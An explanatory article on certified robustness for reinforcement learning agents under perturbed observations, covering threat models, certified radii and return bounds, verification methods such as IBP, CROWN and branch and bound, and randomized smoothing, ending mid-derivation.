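# Certified robustness for reinforcement learning agents: what the guarantees say and how tight the bounds are

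## Perturbed observations and what a certificate states

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to act in an environment. At each step the agent receives an observation, picks an action and collects a numerical reward, and training shifts it towards actions that bring more reward in the long run. Most current agents use a neural network to turn the observation into an action, and a change to the input that a person would hardly notice can completely change the network's output. Certified robustness is the attempt to prove, for a particular trained agent, that no input change below a stated size can do more than a stated amount of damage. The proven statement is called a certificate. Most of the work dates from 2019 or later and concerns small networks that play Atari games or control simulated robots.

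A policy π is the rule that maps an observation to an action. The return is the total reward of an episode, often with a discount factor γ, so that a reward t steps away counts γ^t times as much as one now. The Q-value Q(s, a) is the expected return after taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. A few training algorithms recur in the experiments. A deep Q-network (DQN) estimates the Q-value of each action in a small discrete set and chooses the action with the highest estimate. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), as used for continuous control, trains a network that outputs the mean of a normal distribution over actions, and discourages large policy changes in a single update. Deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG) trains a network that outputs a single continuous action directly.

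Suppose a car drives beside a wall. A sensor reports the distance to the wall with an error of at most 10 cm, and a policy turns the reading into a steering angle. How much worse can the car drive because of the sensor error?

### The state-adversarial decision process

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) formulated this question in the way most later work does. It starts from an ordinary Markov decision process, with states, actions, a reward function R, transition probabilities p and a discount γ, and adds a set B(s) for each state s, containing all the false observations that might replace s. An adversary ν picks one of them, ŝ = ν(s). The policy chooses its action from ŝ, but the environment determines the reward and the next state from the true s and that action.

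So if the car is 1.0 m from the wall and its sensor reads 1.1 m, the car steers as though it had 1.1 m of room, but the wall is still 1.0 m away. The "adversary" can stand for the worst error the sensor could produce.

Other kinds of robustness have similar names. In a robust Markov decision process, the agent observes the true state, but the physics varies, for example the mass or friction of a robot. In a two-player game, an opponent changes the true state. In a partially observable process, observations are noisy, but the noise follows fixed probabilities, and a policy that handles the noise on average may still fail on a single critical observation.

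For a fixed policy the worst case is a definite number. Zhang and colleagues showed that the worst-case value Ṽ of a state satisfies

Ṽ(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σₐ π(a | ŝ) Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γ Ṽ(s′)]

and that applying the right-hand side over and over, from any starting guess, converges to the solution. ŝ appears only inside the policy, while s governs rewards and transitions. In a problem with a few dozen states one can simply compute this. With camera images the minimum runs over a continuum of inputs to a neural network, nobody can list the states, and the exact number is out of reach. Certificates exist because of that gap.

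The same paper gives a toy problem with three states, two actions and γ = 0.99, in which the adversary can replace the observed state with any other. The policy that is optimal without an adversary has a value of 100 from every state. Under the worst adversary its value falls to 0, because the adversary can always make it take the wrong action. A policy that picks either action with equal probability in every state has a value of 50 with or without the adversary. The problem involves no neural network, so the fragility comes from the policy itself. The random policy is perfectly robust only because it ignores its observations, so an agent can have an excellent certificate for the same reason.

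### Norms and budgets

B(s) is nearly always a ball around s, and its radius ε is the perturbation budget. The ℓ∞ ball allows every component of the observation to change by up to ε, independently of the others. The ℓ2 ball limits the Euclidean length of the whole change (the square root of the sum of squares) to ε. If the car has one distance sensor, the two balls are the same. If it has two sensors and the budget is 10 cm, the ℓ∞ ball allows both readings to be wrong by 10 cm at once, while the ℓ2 ball allows equal errors of only about 7 cm in each.

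A budget such as ε = 0.05 means little unless the norm and units are also given. The choice of norm makes a large difference for images. Changing each of 10,000 pixel values by 1/255 stays within an ℓ∞ budget of 1/255 (about 0.004) but has an ℓ2 length of about 0.39. Units also differ between tasks. In their Atari experiments, Zhang and colleagues used an ℓ∞ budget of 1/255 on pixel values scaled to lie between 0 and 1. For simulated robots, they used budgets such as 0.05 for Walker2d and 0.075 for Hopper, measured on normalized state variables.

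A robot's observation may mix positions, angles and torques, so a single ε makes little sense. In *Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Everett, Lütjens and How (2020) therefore gave each component its own limit. They also centered the ball on the observed state rather than the true one, because a deployed agent has access only to the former. This works for a fixed budget because the relation is symmetric. If a reading is within 10 cm of the true position, then the true position is also within 10 cm of the reading.

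Threat models also differ in how they allot the adversary's budget over time. In the process of Zhang and colleagues, the adversary gets a fresh ε at every step. *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Levine and Feizi, 2021) instead fixes one ℓ2 budget for the entire episode, which the adversary may spread out or save up. It is easy to confuse the two conventions, which are hard to compare because they allow different errors. Over 100 readings, an error of 10 cm each time adds up to an ℓ2 total of 1 m (10 cm × √100). An episode budget of 1 m covers that case, but it also covers a single reading that is wrong by a full metre, which a per-step limit of 10 cm forbids. Kumar and colleagues also let each perturbation depend on everything that has happened so far, so their guarantee has to hold against an adversary that saves its budget for the moment when the car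 is nearest the wall.

### What the certificate is about

Suppose first that the car has only three commands: left, straight and right. A certificate can then guarantee that the command at a given state s does not change under small perturbations, meaning that π(ŝ) = π(s) for every ŝ within ε of s. This guarantee applies only to that state and that step. *CROP* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2021) expresses the guarantee as a distance. Each state has some largest perturbation size below which the action stays the same, and the method computes a lower bound on that size, called the certified radius. If the car goes straight at any reading of 1.5 m or more, and it stands at 2.0 m, the true limit is 0.5 m. A certified radius of 0.3 m would be correct but rather cautious.

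One way to assess a whole episode is to count the steps at which the action is certified. Zhang and colleagues reported this action certification rate over 50 episodes, at their budget of 1/255, for DQN agents they had trained with a robustness term. It was 1.000 on Pong and Freeway, 0.984 on BankHeist and 0.475 on RoadRunner. If the rate is 1 for an episode, the adversary cannot change that episode's return. The adversary cannot change the first action, so the game moves to the same next state as it would without the attack (given the same random draws). The same holds at every later step. If even one step is uncertified, this argument fails, because the agent may then reach a state that nobody checked.

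A steering angle is a real number, and almost any change in the reading will move it slightly, so the certificate guarantees a range of actions rather than an unchanged action. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026) expresses this range as a lower and an upper limit for each output of the policy network, valid for every ŝ in an ℓ∞ ball around s. This guarantee, too, covers only one state and one step. If a PPO agent samples its actions, a range for the mean does not contain every sampled action. Even a narrow range of angles does not guarantee a safe drive. Bounding the return requires either a model of the environment or a theorem that limits the loss of return in terms of the size of the action change.

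The most useful guarantee is that the return over the whole episode stays above some level for every allowed sequence of perturbations, even if individual actions change. Kumar and colleagues give the example of Pong, where the paddle's actions hardly matter while the ball is moving away from it. Certificates bound different measures of the return. Kumar and colleagues bound the expected total reward. If the car earns one point for each of 100 steps without touching the wall, a guaranteed expected return of 80 still allows a fair number of crashes. Wu and colleagues bound the expectation, a percentile such as the median, or, in deterministic environments only, the return itself. Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, bound a risk-averse score, (1/β) log E[exp(β × return)] with β below zero,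 which for small β is roughly the mean return minus |β|/2 times its variance.

Zhang and colleagues wrote in 2020 that certifying reward was impossible for most tasks because the dynamics and rewards are too complex. The following year, Wu and colleagues and Kumar and colleagues each published certified reward bounds using randomized smoothing, which replaces the policy with one that acts on noisy copies of the observation. The guarantee covers the smoothed policy, not the original network. Because it relies on a finite number of random samples, it holds with a stated confidence, such as 99%, whereas bounds computed from the network's weights hold with certainty.

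*Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations* (2026) fixes the lowest acceptable value and looks for the largest deviation in the observation model that still guarantees it. This deviation is a certified radius for the return rather than for the action. Everett and colleagues instead certify a lower bound on the Q-value that the network computes. That Q-value is the network's estimate of future reward, so if the estimate is wrong, the bound is not reliable for the return.

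### Attacks, certificates and the true worst case

Researchers also test agents with attacks, which search for a harmful perturbation within the budget. A common attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that most damages the agent's decision and projects the result back into the ball if it lands outside.

Write J* for the true worst-case return of a policy under a given budget. An attack that brings the return down to A proves that J* is no higher than A, since the damage has actually happened. A certificate with level L proves that J* is no lower than L. So L ≤ J* ≤ A. If an attack on the car's sensor cuts its return from 100 to 92 and a certificate guarantees 80, the truth lies somewhere between 80 and 92. (Reported attack scores are averages over a limited number of episodes, so the upper end is itself an estimate.)

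The same reasoning works for a range of actions. Suppose the car steers away from the wall by 10 × (3 − d) degrees at a reading of d metres. At 2.0 m that is 10°, and with an error of up to 10 cm the true range runs from 9° to 11°. Testing only the readings 1.95 and 2.05 m gives 9.5° to 10.5°, which is too narrow. A network could compute the same line through many intermediate quantities, and a bounding method that doesn't fully track how these depend on each other might return 7° to 13°, which is correct but too wide. Some looseness is hard to avoid because, as Everett and colleagues note, finding the exact output range of such a network is NP-complete, meaning that no known method solves it efficiently in general. Practical methods therefore compute an outer bound. If the bound is loose enough to include every possible action, the certificate is vacuous, as when it guarantees an angle between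 −30° and 30° for a car whose steering only turns 30° either way.

Tightness is the gap between the certified bound and the true worst case. In the steering example, the certified range is 4° wider than the true one. The true range is usually unknown, but an attack result limits how large the gap can be. Here the certified range is 6° wide and the attack found a range of 1°, so the gap is at most 5°. For returns, the gap is at most A − L.

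How tight that ceiling is depends entirely on the attack, and attacks have often missed the worst case. In *Breaking the Barrier*, Sun, Gao and Weng (2024) attacked their own smoothed DQN agents at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05. On Freeway the agent scored 34.0 undisturbed and 32.0 under ordinary PGD, so it looked almost immune. They then adapted the attack to account for the smoothing noise, without changing the agents, and the score fell to 6.6. On RoadRunner the score fell from about 47,500 undisturbed to about 17,700 under the ordinary attack and to 0 under the adapted one.

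This problem is older than smoothing. When the agent's policy is fixed, choosing false observations is itself a reinforcement learning problem, in which the adversary's reward is the negative of the agent's. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, trained an adversary to solve it. An ideal solution would give J* exactly, but a trained network only approximates one. Even so, the learned adversary made the simulated robots Ant and HalfCheetah move backwards and collect large negative rewards, whereas an earlier strong attack had made them stop moving. Within months, *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (2021) presented an attack that beat the learned adversary in most cases but needs access to the internals of the agent's network.

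A low certificate is ambiguous in the opposite way. In the 2020 experiments, Zhang and colleagues trained two robust DQN agents for Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21. Both kept a perfect 21.0 under a 10-step PGD attack. Zhang and colleagues could certify every action of the agent trained with a convex relaxation of the network (the kind of bound that also yields certificates), but no actions of the agent trained against PGD perturbations. These results don't show whether the second agent is fragile in ways that PGD missed or is robust but hard to bound.

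Wu and colleagues compared their absolute lower bound L with the return A under a PGD attack and found no gap over a wide range of budgets. When L equals A, both equal the worst-case return J*, so the bound cannot be tightened. This comparison is valid only if L and A refer to the same policy, norm, budget and kind of return. For example, an ℓ∞ attack on the original network does not show how tight an ℓ2 certificate is for its smoothed version.

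"Tight" also has a second meaning in this literature. Kumar and colleagues call their certificate tight because they can construct an environment and a policy for which the worst case exactly equals the bound. This means no better bound can be derived from the same information, which is how often the undisturbed agent reaches a given reward. The worst case for a particular agent playing Pong may still be much milder than the bound.

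If two certificates cover the same policy and the same threat, they can be ranked without knowing J*, because both are valid lower bounds and the higher one is therefore tighter. *Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* (2023) makes this comparison with the method of Kumar and colleagues. It reports tighter bounds as the ℓ2 budget grows, most clearly on Freeway, though the advantage shrinks as the smoothing noise increases. A certificate for one agent can also be compared with the result of an attack on another. On Pong and the pole-balancing task Cartpole, Kumar and colleagues found that the guaranteed average return of their smoothed agents exceeded what undefended agents scored under a practical attack. At an equal budget, this shows that the smoothed agents have the better worst case, even though neither worst case is known exactly.

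## Bounds computed from the network's weights

Each layer of a policy network multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a constant to each component (the bias) and applies a fixed nonlinear function, most often ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which turns negative numbers into zero. A program that has the weights can take a whole set of observations and compute a range that contains every possible output. The methods differ in how they describe the set after each layer, and a crude description makes the final range too wide.

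A policy with one input s and two neurons is enough to show the differences:

a = ReLU(s + 1) − ReLU(s), with s between −0.5 and 0.5

For negative s the second term is zero, so a = s + 1. For positive s the two terms differ by 1, so a = 1. The true range of the action is therefore [0.5, 1].

### Interval bound propagation

Interval bound propagation (IBP) keeps a lower and an upper number for each neuron. Take a linear layer y = Wx + b whose inputs lie between l and u. The smallest possible output pairs each positive weight with the lower end of its input and each negative weight with the upper end, and the largest output does the reverse:

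lower(y) = W⁺l + W⁻u + b

upper(y) = W⁺u + W⁻l + b

W⁺ contains the positive entries of W and W⁻ the negative ones, with zeros elsewhere. ReLU is a nondecreasing function, so it maps the interval [l, u] to [max(0, l), max(0, u)]. The whole calculation takes about as much compute as running the network a few times.

In the example, s + 1 lies in [0.5, 1.5], and ReLU leaves that interval unchanged. ReLU(s) lies in [0, 0.5]. Subtracting the largest second term from the smallest first term gives 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, and the opposite pairing gives 1.5 − 0 = 1.5. IBP therefore returns [0, 1.5], which is three times as wide as the true range. These bounds are valid but loose because, after the first layer, IBP keeps a separate interval for each neuron and does not track that both depend on the same s. The lower bound of 0 requires both neurons to equal 0.5 at once, but the first equals 0.5 only at s =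 −0.5 and the second only at s = 0.5.

This loss compounds with depth. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, measured it as a by-product of splitting a verifier across two GPUs. One version of their program used IBP in place of a tighter method for some hidden neurons. They ran it on handwritten-digit classifiers with 256 neurons per layer, at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.02. The two-layer network needed no replacement, and its bounds matched the original bounds. With four layers, the output bounds were off by about 4 to 6 units at each end, and with six layers, by 750 or more.

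### Linear relaxation

CROWN, a method from 2018, encloses each neuron between two linear functions of its input z. If the range [l, u] of z lies entirely on one side of zero, the neuron is called stable and no approximation is needed, because ReLU(z) is then either z or 0. If the range includes both signs, the neuron is unstable, and

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

for any slope α between 0 and 1. The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU curve over the interval. The lower line passes through the origin.

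CROWN then works backwards from the output. The output is a weighted sum of the neurons in the last hidden layer. To get a lower bound on it, the method replaces each neuron that has a positive weight by its lower line and each neuron that has a negative weight by its upper line. It next writes each z in terms of the layer before, collects the terms and repeats, until only the observation is left. The result is a linear function A·s + d that lies below the output everywhere in the ball. Its minimum over an ℓ∞ ball of radius ε around s₀ is

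A·s₀ − ε‖A‖₁ + d

where ‖A‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients. For an ℓ2 ball, the Euclidean length of A takes the place of that sum. An upper bound follows in the same way with the lines exchanged.

In the example the first neuron is stable, so ReLU(s + 1) = s + 1. The second has l = −0.5 and u = 0.5, which gives αs ≤ ReLU(s) ≤ 0.5s + 0.25. Since the policy subtracts this neuron, its upper line gives the lower bound on the action:

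a ≥ s + 1 − (0.5s + 0.25) = 0.5s + 0.75 ≥ 0.5

and its lower line gives the upper bound:

a ≤ s + 1 − αs = 1 + (1 − α)s ≤ 1.5 − 0.5α

With α = 0 the range is [0.5, 1.5], and with α = 1 it is [0.5, 1], which is exact. CROWN gives a tighter range than IBP here because s appears in one expression, where the two neurons' contributions can cancel.

CROWN is no longer exact on a slightly larger network. *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli, 2025) gives an example with two inputs and two hidden layers of two neurons each. The network's true output range is −33 to about 18.9. IBP gives −56 to 32, which is 70% wider than the true range. CROWN with every free slope set to 0 gives −42 to 24.3, which is 28% wider.

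One backward pass takes about as long as computing a gradient, according to *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial by developers of the verifier α,β-CROWN. But the lines for each hidden neuron depend on the neuron's range, which must be computed first. IBP can compute these ranges quickly. Running CROWN on every hidden neuron gives tighter ranges but takes one backward pass per neuron, so a network with thousands of neurons needs thousands of passes, though a GPU can do many of them together.

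### Searching for the slope

Any lower slope α between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound. α-CROWN treats the final bound as a function of all these slopes and tightens it by gradient steps, keeping each slope between 0 and 1. In the two-neuron policy, the upper bound is 1.5 − 0.5α, which falls as α rises, so the steps raise α to 1 and lower the bound to 1.

The bound is valid even if the search stops early. If the goal is only to prove that the action always stays below 1.2, the search can end as soon as α exceeds 0.6. Every gradient step repeats the backward pass, and the search needs memory to store a slope for each unstable neuron.

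Even the best slopes leave some looseness. In the example of Marzari and colleagues, if the hidden ranges stay fixed, the best slopes only narrow CROWN's result from [−42, 24.3] to about [−40.7, 23.9]. The upper lines have no free slope, and they come closer to the curve only when the neuron's range shrinks.

### Branch and bound

Branch and bound shrinks those ranges by splitting the problem into parts and bounding each one separately. For the two-neuron policy, the interval can be split at s = 0. On the left half, ReLU(s) is 0, so a = s + 1 and the range is [0.5, 1]. On the right half, ReLU(s) is s, so a = 1. Combining the halves gives the exact range, [0.5, 1], whatever slope CROWN started with.

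Cutting the input range into smaller pieces also tightens IBP's bounds, but slowly. On a piece of width w in the right half, IBP returns [1 − w, 1 + w], so it needs 50 pieces there to bring the upper bound within 0.01 of the true value, while CROWN needs one.

A verifier has to choose which input's range to split, and a simple rule is to halve the widest. In their tutorial, Li and colleagues usually prefer the input i with the largest |Aᵢ|(uᵢ − lᵢ), the one whose range contributes most to the current linear bound. Their software bounds tens of thousands of the resulting boxes at once on a GPU. Input splitting suits a controller with few inputs but is infeasible for images, since halving the range of each of 10,000 pixels once produces 2^10,000 boxes.

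For such networks, the verifier splits on neurons instead. It considers two cases for each unstable neuron it splits. When z ≤ 0, ReLU(z) = 0, and when z ≥ 0, ReLU(z) = z. The ReLU is linear in each case, but the backward pass has to use that case's condition on z. In the two-neuron policy, the case s ≤ 0 gives a = s + 1. Maximizing this over the whole interval, without excluding positive s, gives 1.5 again.

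β-CROWN adds the condition to the bound with a multiplier β ≥ 0. When s ≤ 0, the quantity −βs is never negative, so adding it to an upper bound is safe:

a ≤ s + 1 − βs = 1 + (1 − β)s

With β = 1 the bound is 1, which is exact. β-CROWN searches for β with the same gradient steps that α-CROWN uses for the slopes. This is much faster than solving a linear program for each case, as older methods did, but k unstable neurons can still require up to 2^k cases.

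IBP, CROWN and α-CROWN are incomplete methods: they prove the property if their bound is tight enough and otherwise return "unknown". A complete verifier, given enough time, always finds a proof or a counterexample. Branch and bound makes a verifier complete, but its running time can grow exponentially. In practice every run has a time limit, so complete verifiers also return "unknown" when they run out of time. They usually begin with a PGD attack, since a single harmful observation disproves the property, then try an incomplete bound, and branch only if both fail.

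Results from the annual neural network verification competition give an idea of what branching adds. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) includes a deliberately simple baseline that runs a PGD attack, then CROWN, then α-CROWN, with no branching. In the main track, the baseline proved 544 properties, while α,β-CROWN, which adds branching, proved 1,982. The gap was much smaller for counterexamples: the baseline found 1,007 and α,β-CROWN found 1,182. The comparison probably understates what incomplete bounds can do, because the baseline ran without a GPU, the competition counted its results on fewer benchmarks, and some benchmark designers had removed the cases that plain CROWN could prove.

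### Lipschitz constants

Bounds based on a Lipschitz constant take much less computation. A Lipschitz constant of a policy f is a number L such that a change of size δ in the observation never changes the output by more than Lδ. For any perturbation of s₀ within the budget ε, the output therefore lies between f(s₀) − Lε and f(s₀) + Lε. Once L is known, certifying a new state takes one evaluation of the policy.

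The usual way to find an L is to multiply the norms of the layers, where the norm of a layer is the largest factor by which its weights can stretch a vector. ReLU never increases the difference between two inputs, so the product is a valid L. In the two-neuron policy, the first layer sends a change δ in s to the pair (δ, δ), which has length √2·|δ|. The second layer takes the difference of its two inputs and can stretch a vector by at most √2, so L = 2. At s₀ = 0 the action is 1, and with ε = 0.5 the certified range is [0, 2], which is wider than IBP's.

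The true constant is 1. The second layer stretches by √2 only when its two inputs move in opposite directions, and the first layer always moves them in the same direction. Multiplying the norms uses the worst-case direction at every layer, even when no input can produce it. If each layer's factor were twice as large as it should be, ten layers would make L about 1,000 times too large.

Even the true Lipschitz constant L gives only the interval [0.5, 1.5], because L is the policy's steepest slope and limits increases and decreases equally. In the example, the action can fall by 0.5 but cannot rise.

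Designers can avoid most of this looseness by keeping the weight matrices orthogonal during training. An orthogonal matrix preserves the length of every vector, so it stretches no direction more than another, and the product of the norms is 1 at any depth. The resulting policy cannot react sharply, even where a sudden reaction would earn more reward. If its outputs have no extra scaling, a change of 0.1 in the observation moves them by at most 0.1.

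### Networks trained for a particular bound

How loose a method is depends on the weights as well as on the method. The policy

a = 1 − ReLU(−s)

chooses the same action as the two-neuron policy for every s between −0.5 and 0.5. Here −s lies in [−0.5, 0.5] and ReLU(−s) in [0, 0.5], so IBP returns [0.5, 1], which is exact. There is only one neuron, and nothing is left to cancel.

| Method | ReLU(s + 1) − ReLU(s) | 1 − ReLU(−s) |
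|---|---|---|
| True range | [0.5, 1] | [0.5, 1] |
| IBP | [0, 1.5] | [0.5, 1] |
| CROWN, lower slope 0 | [0.5, 1.5] | [0.5, 1] |
| CROWN, lower slope 1 | [0.5, 1] | [0.5, 1.5] |
| Product of layer norms | [0, 2] | [0.5, 1.5] |

The best slope for one network is the worst for the other, and on the second network IBP gives a tighter bound than CROWN with a badly chosen slope. CROWN is usually tighter than IBP, but not for every fixed choice of slopes. Relusplitter, a benchmark in the competition that Ladner and colleagues describe, uses the same effect to make a property harder to prove. It rewrites a network into an equivalent one with more unstable neurons.

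Certified training includes the bound in the training loss. If this is an IBP bound, gradient descent can reduce the bound by making the policy flatter or by moving towards weights with fewer unstable neurons and less cancellation, as in the second policy. Either way, IBP ends up tighter on that network than on an ordinary one. This may partly explain why Zhang and colleagues could certify their Pong agent trained with a convex relaxation but not the one trained against attacks.

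Recent figures on how many cases a verifier can settle come from image classifiers. For the 2026 competition, Konstantin Kaulen trained six convolutional networks with a loss that combines adversarial training and IBP, then ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images per network, with up to 1,000 seconds per image. Ladner and colleagues report that the verifier settled 95% of the 60,000 cases. That is a high share for networks simplified only through their training, but the 5% of cases left unsettled still matter.

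On CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs in ten classes, at an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255, the standard-width network classified 83.5% of the images correctly and had a certified accuracy of 66.0%. A wider version classified 85.4% correctly but had a certified accuracy of only 60.3%. The wider network's certified accuracy may be lower because the network is harder to bound, rather than because it is less robust. The verifier ran out of time on 14.3% of the images for the wider network and on 6.6% for the standard one. If both networks were in fact robust on all their unsettled images, the wider network's robust accuracy would be 74.6% and the standard network's would be 72.6%.

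At the larger budget of 8/255, only about 1.3% of the cases timed out. Stronger training against the bound could explain this, but a larger budget also makes counterexamples easier to find, and finding one settles a case. The certificates came with a large loss of accuracy on undisturbed images, which was down to about 57%.

### Verifiers in 2025 and 2026

α,β-CROWN combines the methods above and won the competition every year from 2021 to 2026. In 2026 it settled 3,164 of the 3,373 cases in the main track. Second place went to Vibecheck, with 3,108, which its developers had built in two months with an AI coding tool. Recent versions of α,β-CROWN also add cutting planes, which are extra linear constraints that exclude impossible combinations of neuron states. As Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, record,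 its developers introduced a further step called Clip-and-Verify that year. It discards portions of a piece that are already settled and tightens the hidden ranges in what remains. They say it cut both problem size and running time by more than half when they verified Lyapunov functions, which serve to prove that a controller is stable.

The 2026 organizers set problems on networks of very different sizes. The ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks have 300 neurons and five inputs. The CIFAR-100 image classifiers have 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters, and the largest network, VGGNet16, has 138 million. Parameter count is a poor guide to difficulty, which depends more on how many neurons the perturbation budget makes unstable. Some of the VGGNet16 cases let only a single pixel change, while the vision transformers had to be cut down to about 70,000 parameters.

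Reinforcement learning policies are small by this standard. A Hopper policy with two hidden layers of 64 neurons has about 5,000 parameters, and the classic Atari DQN has about 1.7 million. Time is the harder limit. At 100 seconds per state, the time limit for each CIFAR-100 case, certifying one episode of 1,000 steps would take 28 hours. Training visits millions of states, which leaves room for IBP or perhaps a few CROWN passes at each of them. (The same verifiers can also bound a policy together with a model of the physics it controls.)

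Memory is another limit, and more GPUs have helped only partly. Vorobyov and Ilyushin split the weights between two GPUs and assembled each layer only when the computation reached it. The bounds were bit-for-bit identical to those from one GPU, and peak memory fell by 34 to 39% on wide networks under plain CROWN. With branch and bound, the method saved almost no memory because it does not divide the slopes. On one digit classifier, the slopes for all the cases under examination took up about 1.5 GB, while the weights took up 1.5 MB. They did not test the method on more than two GPUs.

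These proofs normally assume exact arithmetic. George, Cruden and colleagues (2026) point out in *TorchLean* that rounding in the deployed network can invalidate them.

Marzari and colleagues give up certainty to get tighter bounds. They draw random observations from the ball, record the smallest and largest value at each hidden neuron, and use these as the ranges for the linear relaxation. Sampled ranges lie inside the true ones, so the resulting lines fit more closely. The statistical guarantee limits how much of the ball can produce values outside the sampled ranges. For a single neuron, 459 samples are enough to say with 99% confidence that at most 1% of the ball produces a value above the largest one seen. Marzari and colleagues also derive limits on how large such an excess can be. They report certified budgets up to 3.62 times those of worst-case methods on image classifiers, and answers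 for competition cases that exact verifiers had left open.

They justify the trade by arguing that a worst-case proof treats one rare harmful input the same as a large dangerous region. This argument makes sense when the errors come from a noisy sensor, but it is much weaker against an adversary. For example, if a neuron adds up the changes to 10,000 pixels, each at most ε in size, random changes mostly cancel, and the largest sum among 459 samples is typically around 175ε. An adversary who raises every pixel by ε reaches 10,000ε.

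## Bounds computed by adding random noise

Randomized smoothing also relies on random samples, but unlike the method of Marzari and colleagues, it gives a guarantee for every perturbation in the ball. It does this by changing the policy. Before each decision, a program makes many copies of the observation, adds fresh noise to each copy, runs the network on all of them and combines the outputs into one action. The network is called the base policy, and the whole procedure is called the smoothed policy. The noise is usually Gaussian, which means that each component of each copy receives an independent random number drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ.

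Suppose the car's base policy goes straight at any reading of 1.5 m or more and steers away from the wall below that. It also wrongly steers away at readings between 2.10 and 2.11 m, so at 2.0 m, an error of 10 cm is enough to change its command. With σ = 0.5 m, fewer than 1% of the noisy copies land in that faulty range, and about 83% still produce "straight". A small error in the reading shifts all the copies slightly and barely changes that share.

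### How fast a smoothed probability can change

Let p(s) be the probability that the base policy chooses a particular action when its input is s plus noise. Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is at most z, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability back into a number of standard deviations, so that Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0, Φ⁻¹(0.841) ≈ 1 and Φ⁻¹(0.977) ≈ 2. The central theorem is that for any perturbation δ

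|σΦ⁻¹(p(s + δ)) − σΦ⁻¹(p(s))| ≤ ‖δ‖₂

Randomized smoothing assumes nothing about the network. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proves its bound for image classifiers by considering the worst possible base classifier.

Fix δ and suppose that p(s) = p. The action occupies some unknown region of the observation space, and noise around s lands in that region with probability p. The worst region is the one that noise around s + δ hits least often. To find it, compare how likely the two noise clouds are to produce a given point x. The ratio of their densities is

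exp(δ·(x − s)/σ² − ‖δ‖₂²/(2σ²))

which depends only on how far x lies from s in the direction of δ, and grows with that distance. The worst region therefore contains all the points on the near side of a flat boundary at right angles to δ. Any other region of probability p includes some points beyond the boundary and misses an equally probable set of points in front of it. Exchanging one set for the other keeps the probability around s at p and lowers the probability around s + δ. (This is the reasoning of the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result on statistical tests.)

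For the near side to have probability p, the boundary must lie at a distance of σΦ⁻¹(p) from s. It is ‖δ‖₂ closer to s + δ, so

p(s + δ) ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(p(s)) − ‖δ‖₂/σ)

Applying Φ⁻¹ to both sides and multiplying by σ gives one half of the theorem. Swapping s and s + δ gives the other half.

Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) obtained the same result by bounding a gradient in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*. Their version applies to the noisy average of any function with values between 0 and 1, which matters for Q-values.

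The conversion through Φ⁻¹ makes the guarantee much stronger. A simpler argument, which Sun and colleagues also give, limits the slope of p itself to about 0.8/σ. If one action has a probability of 0.9 and the other 0.1, this limit guarantees that their order stays the same for perturbations up to 0.50σ, while the theorem guarantees it up to 1.28σ.

### From probabilities to a radius

Let p₁ be the probability of the most likely action at s and p₂ the probability of the runner-up. A perturbation δ can lower σΦ⁻¹(p₁) by at most ‖δ‖₂ and raise σΦ⁻¹(p₂) by at most ‖δ‖₂. The runner-up can draw level only if these two changes together close the gap, so the action stays the same for every perturbation shorter than

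R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

With only two actions, p₂ = 1 − p₁ and the formula becomes R = σΦ⁻¹(p₁).

For the flawed car at 2.0 m, p₁ is 0.834 and p₂ is 0.166, which gives a certified radius of 0.48 m. The smoothed policy's true limit is just under 0.50 m, and the base policy's is 0.10 m. Without the flaw, p₁ would be 0.841 and the certified radius would be 0.5 m, equal to the true limit. The bound would be exact because the base policy would have a single flat boundary, which is the worst case in the proof.

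No formula can certify a larger radius than R from p₁ and p₂ alone. Cohen and colleagues showed that for any perturbation longer than R, some base classifier with the same two probabilities has a smoothed output that changes. As with the return certificate of Kumar and colleagues, the bound may still be loose for a particular network.

For a given p₁, a larger σ gives a larger certified radius, but more noise also hides more of the observation and lowers p₁. On ImageNet, a large set of photographs in 1,000 classes, Cohen and colleagues' smoothed classifier was right on 67% of undisturbed images at σ = 0.25 and on 44% at σ = 1. With σ = 0.25, they could certify 49% of images as correct up to an ℓ2 radius of 0.5. Certifying a radius of 3 required σ = 1, and they could do it for only 12% of images. The noise added to the network's input is also much larger than the disturbances the certificate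 covers. With 10,000 pixels, the noise on one copy has a length of about 100σ, while certified radii are rarely more than a few σ.

### Averages, votes and medians

Wu and colleagues average the Q-values of each action over the noisy copies and choose the action with the highest average. The theorem needs a quantity between 0 and 1, so they take the lowest and highest possible Q-values, Vmin and Vmax, and rescale:

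R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹((Q̄₁ − Vmin)/(Vmax − Vmin)) − Φ⁻¹((Q̄₂ − Vmin)/(Vmax − Vmin)))

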